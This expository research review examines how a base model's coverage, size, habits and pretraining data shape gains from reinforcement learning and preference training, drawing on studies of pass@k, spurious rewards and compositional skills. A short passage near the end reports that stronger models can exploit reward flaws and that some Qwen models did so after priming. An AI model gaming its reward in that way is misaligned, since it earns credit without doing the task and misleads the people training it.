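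Chen and colleagues explain the gap using the logarithmic loss. If a model gives a training response only 1/N of its true probability, its log-likelihood on that example is log N lower than the true distribution's. A model that did this on many examples would fit the data worse than the true distribution does, so training to maximise likelihood would not select it. The penalty grows with N, so training most strongly discourages the worst gaps in coverage.

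A model can have good coverage even when its KL divergence is infinite. Suppose 1 in 2,000 examples has a rare property, and the training set contains 1,000 examples. There is a 61% chance that none of them has the property. In that case, the best-fitting model gives the property a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite, but the model still covers 99.95% of cases.

The general theorem gives a bound on the coverage profile that shrinks as the number of training examples grows, and part of the bound also shrinks as N increases. For simple linear models, the bound depends on response length only through a logarithm, whereas the KL divergence can grow in proportion to length. In the graph experiments, KL divergence at the end of training was likewise proportionally higher for longer problems, but coverage was about the same.

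The theorem applies to a model that fits its training data as well as possible. If a model is instead trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, which goes through the data once in small steps, its coverage can worsen as sequences get longer. Chen and colleagues prove that rescaling each batch's gradient fixes this for linear models. They speculate that Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, has a similar benefit because it also rescales gradients.

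If good responses to a task are missing from the training data, the theorem gives no reason to expect the model to cover them. If 10% of responses drawn from the data distribution are correct, the model inherits much of that coverage but needs roughly ten times as many samples. This may be why reinforcement learning works so well on school mathematics, which people have written about at length. A new behaviour that developers want from an AI assistant may have few examples on the internet.

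The link between coverage and best-of-N has been proved, but whether it extends to reinforcement learning is less certain. Chen and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often fails when coverage is poor, and that nobody knows the minimum coverage it requires. Their measure can also underestimate a model's chances on reasoning tasks, because it compares the probabilities of entire texts, and a model may reach the right answer through reasoning that looks nothing like the target's.

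### Borrowing coverage from other reward models

A developer can also explore with policies other than the starting model. Many open reward models already reflect part of what people want, and a policy trained on one of them may produce good responses more often than the starting model does. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies how to use such policies to reduce the number of human comparisons. The rewards could come from a reward model trained for another language, a large language model acting as judge, or a formula that measures similarity to expert summaries.

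The developer doesn't know beforehand which source is good. Huang and colleagues prove that under a KL penalty, a policy's performance indicates how well it covers the best policy:

E[π*(y | x)/π(y | x)] ≤ 1 + κ · [J(π*) − J(π)]/β

The average on the left is over the best policy's responses. J is the penalised objective under the true human reward, and κ grows roughly as exp(2R/β), where R is the largest reward. When a policy's score is close to the best possible, the right-hand side is close to 1, so the policy can't miss much of what the best policy does.

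Without the KL penalty, if the two best responses earn almost the same reward, a policy that always writes one of them is nearly optimal but never writes the other. The penalty rules out such a policy because the best policy under it keeps some probability on every response that the starting model can produce.

Their algorithm therefore collects data with whichever source policy seems to score highest. It also adds to the candidates a policy trained offline on all the comparisons collected so far. They prove that, after enough rounds, this added policy approaches the best policy at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of comparisons, regardless of how many possible responses there are. A version that needs less computation chooses sources by their win rate against the policy in training. Huang and colleagues report that this version helped T5, an older family of language models, learn to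 summarise.

Unlike ordinary AI feedback, this method still uses human comparisons to determine the goal. If a source reward model is biased, its policy may waste some comparisons, but the final policy isn't trained to reproduce that bias.

The bound's usefulness depends heavily on β. With rewards up to 1 and β = 1, κ is about 9.3, so a policy that falls short by 0.1 has an average ratio of at most 1.9. At β = 0.1, κ is about 485 million, and the same shortfall allows a ratio of 485 million, which is no better than the limit that already applies to every policy under consideration. The theorem therefore supports choosing sources by performance when the penalty is strong, but the method needs support from experiments when the penalty is weak and the model has to move far from its starting point.

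### From linear policies to real networks

Foster and colleagues' linear softmax policies correspond roughly to a language model in which only the last layer changes. Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning a large model also leaves its internal features nearly fixed. But reinforcement learning normally updates every layer, and new features might emerge during training. Foster and colleagues regard efficient exploration with nonlinear policies as perhaps the most important question their work leaves open.

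The lower bound also describes a worst case. In the problem used to prove it, the hidden response shares no features with any other response that earns a reward, so nothing the algorithm learns from other responses helps it find the hidden one. Real skills overlap, so a model that can't yet solve a hard equation may improve by practising easier ones, and the hard solution may become more probable before the model ever finds it. Training on varied problems could therefore succeed even when the starting model's coverage of the hardest ones is very low, though the theory doesn't predict how often.

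Foster and colleagues also simplify access to the model. Their algorithms see only samples and the samples' features, whereas a developer can calculate the exact probability the model assigns to any text. They acknowledge that a similar lower bound might be harder to prove if algorithms could use those probabilities.

Foster and colleagues show that, in theory, SpannerSampling also works with human preference comparisons instead of scores, but the number of comparisons then includes an extra factor of about exp(R_max). This factor is about 2.7 if rewards differ by at most 1, but about 22,000 if they differ by up to 10. Large rewards raise the number of comparisons for the same reason as in Zhu and colleagues' bound.

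The lower bound also applies only to algorithms that have to find the good response by sampling. If a person can write that response, the developer can raise its probability by supervised fine-tuning on it.

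## Experiments that vary the starting model

Researchers can test how much reinforcement learning depends on a strong starting model by changing the model while keeping the training the same. "Strong" can mean that the model has more parameters, that it scores higher on a benchmark before training, or that it already shows certain behaviours, such as checking its own work. Commercial models tend to improve in all these ways at once, but experiments can separate them. So far, a model's existing behaviours have been a better predictor of its gains than its size or benchmark score.

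### Translations that were nearly right

Some of the earliest evidence comes from machine translation. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, simulated the choice of a single token. They took the starting probabilities of 30,715 tokens from a trained translation model and set a reward of 2 for the correct token, 1 for any other token in the model's initial top ten, and 0 for the rest. The policy gradient made the correct token the most probable within 100,000 updates only if it initially ranked second. If it initially ranked below fourth, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates, about as many as in a real training run.

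The real German-to-English system already ranked the right token first in about two-thirds of contexts. In about half of the others, it ranked the right token fourth or lower. If the real system behaves like the simulation, training could correct the model's choice in at most one context in six. Reinforcement learning raised the system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, from 30.31 to 30.73.

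A constant reward of 1 for every translation raised the score to 30.72. This can happen because training without a baseline makes whatever the model samples more probable. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. Sampling the likely token, which happens nine times out of ten, raises its log-odds slightly, while sampling the other token lowers them by nine times as much. The changes cancel on average, but a translation system meets most contexts only a few times, so in most of them the likely token becomes likelier. Choshen and colleagues suspected that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning in translation came from this effect.

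*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) replied that the original experiment had left the model little to learn. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found gains of only about 0.5 BLEU when the model had already trained on the same kind of text. But when they adapted a system to an unfamiliar kind of text, the policy gradient raised BLEU from 20.4 to 22.6. Subtracting an average reward as a baseline raised it to 24.5, and a related method that samples five translations per sentence reached 27.1. A constant reward did not improve BLEU.

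According to both papers, these methods need a pretrained model. Kiegeland and Kreutzer write that the methods would all fail from random weights, because no sampled translation would earn any reward. But their results show that a low starting score doesn't prevent learning. The system that started at 20 gained much more than the one that started at 34, since it had more to learn and its flawed translations still earned partial credit.

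### Model size and human preferences

Model size seems to affect the side effects of preference training as well as its result. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The smaller models' scores on standard language benchmarks fell, a side effect known as the alignment tax. The 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models improved on the same benchmarks when the prompt contained no worked examples, and maintained their scores when it did.

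Training a small model to follow instructions can still make it much more useful. OpenAI's raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no such training. Larger InstructGPT models did better still. InstructGPT's benchmark scores dropped during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the training. This drop, called the alignment tax, therefore depends on the training method as well as on model size.

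More recent results are mixed. Hou and colleagues found that larger policies gained less from a fixed reward model, but Razin and colleagues' results suggest that the ranking of starting models may depend on the reward model. Most controlled comparisons from 2025 and 2026 use mathematics or other checkable tasks, and there seems to be no reliable curve relating a model's size to its gain from training on human preferences.

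### Does alignment only select a style?

Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023) that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases.

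In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin and colleagues had a chat model write answers and checked how its base model ranked each token. For Llama-2-7B, the base model ranked the chat model's token first at 78% of positions and in its top three at 92%. Most of the differences were stylistic, such as greetings and safety disclaimers. This resembles the translation results, in which reinforcement learning could promote only tokens that already ranked near the top.

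These percentages understate the change. At each position, the base model is given the text that the chat model has written so far, so it only has to continue that answer rather than produce one on its own. In a 200-token answer, 8% is 16 tokens outside the base model's top three, and a few tokens near the beginning can determine whether the model helps or refuses.

Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Raters initially judged the models competitive with ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed that the models had copied its style and closed little of the gap in ability. This supports the idea that style is easy to learn, but good ratings can't prove that style is all a model needs. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that performance on tasks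 such as mathematics and coding kept improving as a power law with the number of fine-tuning examples. If training only selected a format, a few examples should have been enough.

These studies all used supervised fine-tuning or compared finished models, so they don't test reinforcement learning directly. Large-scale reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 71.0%. That gain is hard to describe as a change of style, unless "style" includes ways of reasoning.

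### Habits that training can reinforce

How a base model reasons can matter more for RL than its starting score. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used 250 steps of PPO to train two 3-billion-parameter base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

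Before training, Qwen checked its results, abandoned failing approaches (backtracking), set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama. Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions that demonstrated these habits. With the same reinforcement learning, Llama now did as well as Qwen or better. This worked only when the examples included backtracking. During reinforcement learning, the model backtracked and checked its results more often and dropped some of the other habits.

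Llama did as well with example solutions that all ended in wrong answers as with correct ones. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left it at around 30% to 35%, so longer responses alone weren't enough. But the wrong solutions still demonstrated a sensible way to search, so the result doesn't mean example quality is irrelevant.

Larger models don't necessarily have these habits. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of them than the 3-billion-parameter Llama but fewer than the small Qwen model, and it rarely backtracked. Pretraining data may explain the difference between Llama and Qwen. Gandhi and colleagues trained the small Llama further on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text selected for these habits, and reinforcement learning then brought it to about Qwen's level. When they used a control set with few such habits instead, the model improved little.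 A Qwen model had rewritten both sets into the same format, so exposure to Qwen's writing can't account for the different results. However, all the reinforcement learning used a single game, and other tasks may depend on other habits.

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) trained models from scratch to control the pretraining data completely. The pretraining mixtures included three sets of worked mathematics problems, two with solutions in different styles of code and one with solutions in ordinary language. After pretraining, a 150-million-parameter model used all three formats. Within one pass through the GSM8K problems, PPO made the model write almost exclusively in one format, and most of the accuracy gain came during that shift.

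Reinforcement learning usually settled on the format that had been most accurate, but not always. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in one code style and 28% in another, more accurate style, and training switched it to the second. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of the less accurate style in the pretraining data. The new model started with a similar mix of formats, but reinforcement learning settled on the less accurate style, and the final accuracy was lower. The output before reinforcement learning therefore didn't predict which format the model would end up using.

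Model size also changed the outcome. A larger model, with 1 billion parameters, moved towards ordinary language when trained on the three-format mixture, although it used that format least at the start and one of the code formats was more accurate. It may have been better able than the smaller model to improve its reasoning in words. Under a stronger KL penalty, the smaller model kept some variety in format and lost little accuracy.

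### Equal scores, different gains

Two checkpoints can have the same benchmark score and respond very differently to the same reinforcement learning. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Two checkpoints each solved 3.5% of a set of newly generated arithmetic word problems. After training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%. A checkpoint from the end of pretraining started lower, at 2.5%, but gained 79.5 percentage points on average.

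Base models with the same average score can differ in how their successes are distributed across problems. GRPO can learn from problems that a model solves occasionally, but not from those it solves reliably or never solves. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) found that a base model's pass@k, which is more sensitive to occasional successes than its average score is, generally rose and fell with its score after reinforcement learning.

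Bansal and colleagues also compared the effects of a larger model and better-chosen pretraining data. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to its checkpoints. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, reinforcement learning raised the model's GSM8K score from about 2% to 18%, though some runs at this stage failed completely. The gains were smaller on harder competition problems. A 4-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same 50 billion tokens started and finished higher, but it gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the smaller model's pretraining increased the gain substantially.

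Model size still matters, because a developer usually cares about the final score. The extra tokens also closely matched the test, and a larger model might need more than 50 billion tokens to show its advantage.

Having every necessary skill may not be enough either. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models to move the first digit of a five-digit string to the end and to add 3 to the first digit. The test problems required sequences of two to four operations that included both. Some checkpoints were also trained on 100 or 300 worked sequences before reinforcement learning.

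| Training before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| The same, plus 100 sequences | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| The same, plus 300 sequences | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

The figures are success rates per response before and after the same reinforcement learning. In the first row, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but before training none solved any test problem in 64 attempts. Reward required a fully correct solution, so the two Qwen models had no reward to learn from. Gemma improved because it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. This fits the theory of coverage and shows that very few successes on training problems can be enough for a model to improve, even if it initially scores zero on the test.

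### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward says nothing about the answer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with progressively worse ones:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
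| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The same rewards mostly failed on other model families. Llama and OLMo models barely improved with random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. Even Qwen's score on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model, changed by only −0.4 to +4.5 points with rewards not based on the correct answer.

GRPO subtracts the average reward of each group, so the constant-reward effect from translation can't explain this. Shao and colleagues instead attribute the gain to clipping, which favours responses that are already likely. With the usual limit of 20%, clipping tends to keep a token that starts at a probability of 50% between 40% and 60%. For a token that starts at 85%, the range is 68% to 102%. Since no probability can exceed 100%, clipping never limits how much this token's probability can rise,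 but it does help to raise it again if it falls below 68%. Random rewards can therefore strengthen the model's existing tendencies.

One such habit was writing Python code as part of the reasoning, without running it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. If accuracy with and without code stayed the same, switching every answer to code would raise overall accuracy by only 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards, so something else must have improved too.

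Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was mostly recalling answers. They gave it the same completion test that had pointed to contamination in the general Qwen2.5-7B. It reproduced the rest of a MATH500 problem 54.6% of the time, but never did so on a benchmark released after the model. They then generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps. When they trained on the 5-step and 10-step problems, only correct rewards brought steady improvement, while random rewards gave unstable results. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that training with spurious rewards makes Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

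Part of the apparent gain also comes from the prompt format. Qwen's base models score much lower when the problem is in the official chat format, so training that adapts the model to this format looks like an improvement in mathematics.

*Mirage or Method?* showed with logic puzzles that memorisation can't be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) also reports gains on uncontaminated benchmarks, and suggests that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers that a random reward could reinforce.

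Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining. The other had gone through another 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a stage of further text prediction on selected high-quality data. With responses written by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With responses written by the later checkpoint, the earlier model gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both models, so the difference in gains must come from the models themselves.

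In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, random rewards raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never passed 23%. The training may simply make the model more consistent at giving the kind of response the instruction calls for.

Random rewards are still a poor way to train a model. The most striking results come from the best of many runs, and picking the best run requires the correct answers. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints of OLMo-2, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with faulty rewards, describes the cause of the gains as unsettled because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Memorised answers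 probably explain much of the gain on MATH500, while the models' existing habits probably explain the gains on new problems.

### Small models and large teachers

DeepSeek's researchers compared reinforcement learning on a smaller model with distillation from a larger one. They trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. The same base model scored 72.6% after supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from a 671-billion-parameter base model, scored 71.0% through reinforcement learning alone.

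Yu and colleagues later closed only a little of that gap with a better algorithm, DAPO, which raised the same Qwen base model to 50%. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the large and small base models came from different companies and had different pretraining data. The distilled model also benefited from the computation used to train its teacher. The result does show that the smaller model was capable of solving these problems, and that reinforcement learning from its own attempts hadn't taught it how.

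### Which behaviours a preference model can reinforce

For alignment, the behaviors that matter might include admitting uncertainty, asking what a user means, or refusing only the harmful part of a request. If a starting model almost never does these things, preference training has little to reinforce, however large the model is. A few demonstrations might help, as they did in Countdown, but Gandhi and colleagues didn't test this on human preferences.

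The results with random rewards also suggest a control. When a new kind of feedback improves a Qwen model, a developer can train another copy with the same feedback randomly reassigned among responses. If that copy improves nearly as much, the first model learned little from its feedback about what people want. For a similar reason, Shao and colleagues recommend trying several model families.

A strong starting model may also be better at exploiting mistakes in the reward. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model can't exploit a flaw if it is too weak to produce the response that triggers it. In one case the review describes, Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting the reward even after researchers had primed it to do so, while Qwen models of similar size did not. A model that can produce a wider range of good responses can therefore also produce more of the bad responses that wrongly receive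 high rewards.

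## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the starting model lacks

When reinforcement learning raises a model's score, the model may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may only have become more reliable on problems it already solved sometimes. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about how much of the gain in mathematics and coding comes only from better reliability. Differences in how often the starting model succeeded before training can account for many of the apparent contradictions in their results.

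### Giving the untrained model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared the pass@k of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after GRPO on mathematics problems. With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved clearly more problems. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. Coding and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

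Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 5% of attempts, so its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@100 is 99%. After training, it solves 80 of the problems in 90% of attempts and never solves the other 20. Its pass@1 has risen to 72%, but its pass@100 has fallen to 80%. Yue and colleagues saw a similar shift in real success rates. After training, more problems had success rates near 100%, fewer had rates of 10% or 20%, and more had a rate of exactly zero.

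As training went on in one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Sampling 32 responses per problem instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly. Adding a small KL penalty lowered pass@128 considerably, although it might be expected to preserve variety.

Unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every value of k. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of distillation can introduce new ways of reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning as currently practised stays within the limits of the base model.

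Even if reinforcement learning adds no new abilities, better reliability is very useful, because a user normally sees one response and, for most requests, has no program that could pick a good one out of 256. The trained models' pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so they could improve much further without any new abilities.

### Lucky answers and unlikely steps

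Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, so lucky guesses can inflate it when k is large. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@128 of 12% and a pass@1,024 of 64%.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 questions at least once but less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one response contained correct reasoning. For the trained model, the count was 23 out of 25. On AIME, the count was five out of six for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and four out of six for the trained model. So luck seems to explain only a few of the base models' successes, although the AIME sample is tiny. Luck explains even less in coding, where a program can hardly pass a full set of unit tests by accident.

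Their other argument is weaker. They measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model, using perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. These solutions were about as predictable as the base model's own most predictable ones. But the test used only two AIME problems, and averaging over tokens can obscure an improbable step that the solution depends on. For example, if a 1,000-token solution depends on one token that has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the base model, that token raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

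No sharp line separates a new ability from one that was very rare before training. A language model normally gives every possible response some probability, so with unlimited attempts even a poor model would solve every problem. Any claim that training added an ability therefore needs a stated number of attempts.

### Training for longer

Studies that found no new abilities may have trained their models too briefly. In 2025, Nvidia researchers published ProRL, a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning that runs for thousands of updates on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. Like DAPO, it discards groups of answers that all receive the same reward. It also periodically resets the reference model in the KL penalty so that the policy can keep moving away from its starting point. The researchers concluded that long training extends the range of problems a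 model can solve, especially in areas that pretraining covered poorly.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including several of ProRL's developers, retested ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter models in *The Invisible Leash*, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. They compared the models question by question because an unchanged total can hide gains and losses that cancel out. Of 3,404 questions, the later ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that its starting model had solved at least once.

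ProRL's effect on Reasoning Gym puzzles varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, it raised pass@1 from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both the ProRL model and its starting model solved every question. On a task about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model led the starting model 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed 30% to 40% with 1,024. On three other tasks, including a harder graph-colouring one, the ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

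Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If both models solve a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, a test with that many attempts has a 23% chance of recording a gain and the same chance of recording a loss. Chance inflates both counts equally, so it can't explain why there were 3.6 times as many losses as gains. However, the starting model had less to gain than most, because it was already a distilled reasoning model and solved three-quarters of the questions before training.

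The trained model's answers also became more alike. In an earlier ProRL model, the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, while token entropy, the model's uncertainty over individual tokens, rose from 0.44 to 0.52. A developer who tracks only token entropy could miss this loss of variety.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, offer an explanation of how an update can reduce the probability of correct answers. Reinforcing the correct responses in a sample takes probability away from everything outside the sample, including correct responses that happened not to come up. They analyse a single update to the choice of one token, in which a token of probability p contributes to this side effect in proportion to

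p²(1 − p)^N

on average, where N is the number of samples. The factor (1 − p)^N is the chance that the token never comes up. For a token with a probability of 1%, this chance is 85% with 16 samples and 0.6% with 512.

They then took a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 updates and continued its training in two ways. With 16 responses per problem, its mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 62.0 in 134 hours. With 512 responses per problem, but fewer problems per update, it reached 62.9 in 123 hours. The second run took less time but sampled more responses, about 14 million compared with about 10 million. These are average scores, so they don't show whether the larger groups prevented the losses that appear at high k.

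Researchers also disagree about whether training first narrows or first widens the range of problems a model can solve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) presents theory and experiments in which the range narrows early in training and widens again with prolonged training. Wu and colleagues observed the opposite order in a run of 300 updates. Coverage on two of six benchmarks grew slightly at first but ended below where it began, and pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. Three hundred updates may be too few to reach the later widening.

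### Learning to combine functions

All these experiments use problems that may resemble the pretraining data, so a success might reflect a skill the model already had. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this by giving 25 simple text functions meaningless names such as "func_16". One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another reverses the text. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first learned to predict what each function does from its name alone. It then trained with reinforcement learning on problems with two nested functions, such as removing the repeats from "aabbc" and reversing the result, which gives "cba". The test problems combined functions that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning stage.

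| Training after the single functions | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Training on pairs of functions, and nothing longer, also raised accuracy on problems with four functions from about 1% to 15%. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. On problems with five, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024 attempts.

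The kind of mistake also changed. On problems with three functions, more than half of the starting model's responses ignored the nesting altogether. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, none of the responses did, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function.

The habit of combining steps carried over to Countdown, the number game from Gandhi and colleagues' experiments. When the model had already practised basic Countdown, training on text functions raised its accuracy on three-number problems from about 17% to 35%. Without that practice, the transfer failed completely.

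Yuan and colleagues think that earlier studies missed such gains because they tested models on problems the models could already solve, or never trained them on combinations of skills. The lack of training on combinations would explain the results of *OMEGA* (2025), in which models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning but still failed when a problem required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on individual skills did much less for combined tasks, while training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills.

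But the Llama model already solved about 5% of the problems with three functions before reinforcement learning, and at that rate 56% of groups of 16 responses contain at least one success. Its training data presumably also included a lot of computer code, in which nested functions are common. Reinforcement learning turned an occasional success into a reliable method that also worked on longer problems. This went beyond reweighting answers the model already gave, but it didn't amount to inventing a method from scratch.

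### When knowing the parts is not enough

In Qu's experiment with two operations on five-digit strings, some checkpoints did not succeed even occasionally. Besides the checkpoints that learned both the rotation and the addition, Qu prepared three checkpoints of each model that learned only the rotation. One of the three was then trained on 100 worked sequences and another on 300. Qu tested each checkpoint with 64 attempts at each of 150 problems, trained it with the same 150 GRPO updates, and tested it again. Qu repeated the reinforcement learning with three random seeds and averaged the results.

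The pass@64 figures before and after reinforcement learning show whether it brought new problems within reach.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Rotation, plus 100 sequences | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Rotation, plus 300 sequences | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |
| Both operations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
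| Both operations, plus 100 sequences | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| Both operations, plus 300 sequences | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

Pass@64 rose for every checkpoint that had some initial success, and by a wide margin unless it was already high. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics. However, 64 attempts is a modest number, and a starting model might catch up if given many thousands.

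Gemma, which learned despite failing every test attempt, had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems. If each of the six produced one success in 64 tries, Gemma's success rate was about 1 in 21,000. The test before training consisted of 9,600 responses, and at that rate there was a 64% chance that all of them would fail. A score of zero on the test was therefore weak evidence that Gemma had nothing to learn from. A developer who wants to know whether reinforcement learning can get started should sample many responses to the training problems themselves.

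The models in the third row of the table learned the addition only from the worked sequences, and they nearly always failed when Qu asked them to perform it by itself. A test of separate skills can therefore miss something a model can do in context. Qu had proposed that developers measure both the separate skills and the rate of complete solutions before reinforcement learning, but acknowledges that the experiment doesn't establish that measuring the skills improves predictions once the rate of complete solutions is known.

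Other experiments with artificial tasks also suggest that a few examples of combining skills can make reinforcement learning more effective. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that could do each part of a chain of arithmetic problems gained nothing from reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. It improved substantially on those chains when its supervised training had included two-part chains. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% on chains of four text functions. A supervised warm-up on combinations reached 40% to 48% on two versions of the task, and reinforcement learning then raised this to between 50% and 61%, with half as many training tokens in total.

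### Controlling the pretraining data

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled all of their models' training data. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems, each needing 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models further with GRPO on problems of various lengths and tested them on problems needing up to 20 operations. A response counted as correct only if every step and the answer were right, which removes most lucky guesses.

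Zhang and colleagues found that on problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever problems the model trained on. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20. Training on problems that were much too easy or much too hard didn't have this effect. They call the useful range the model's "edge of competence", and recommend choosing problems that the model fails on the first attempt but solves within many, then repeating the selection as it improves.

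A second set of experiments varied the setting of the problems, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Pretraining covered one setting fully and included only the simplest two-operation problems from another. When those simple problems made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning couldn't carry the model's skills over to the second setting. At 1% it could, even for problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 1% is around 100 million tokens.

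Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed amount of computation between reinforcement learning and mid-training on problems of 11 to 14 operations. On the hardest problems, the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

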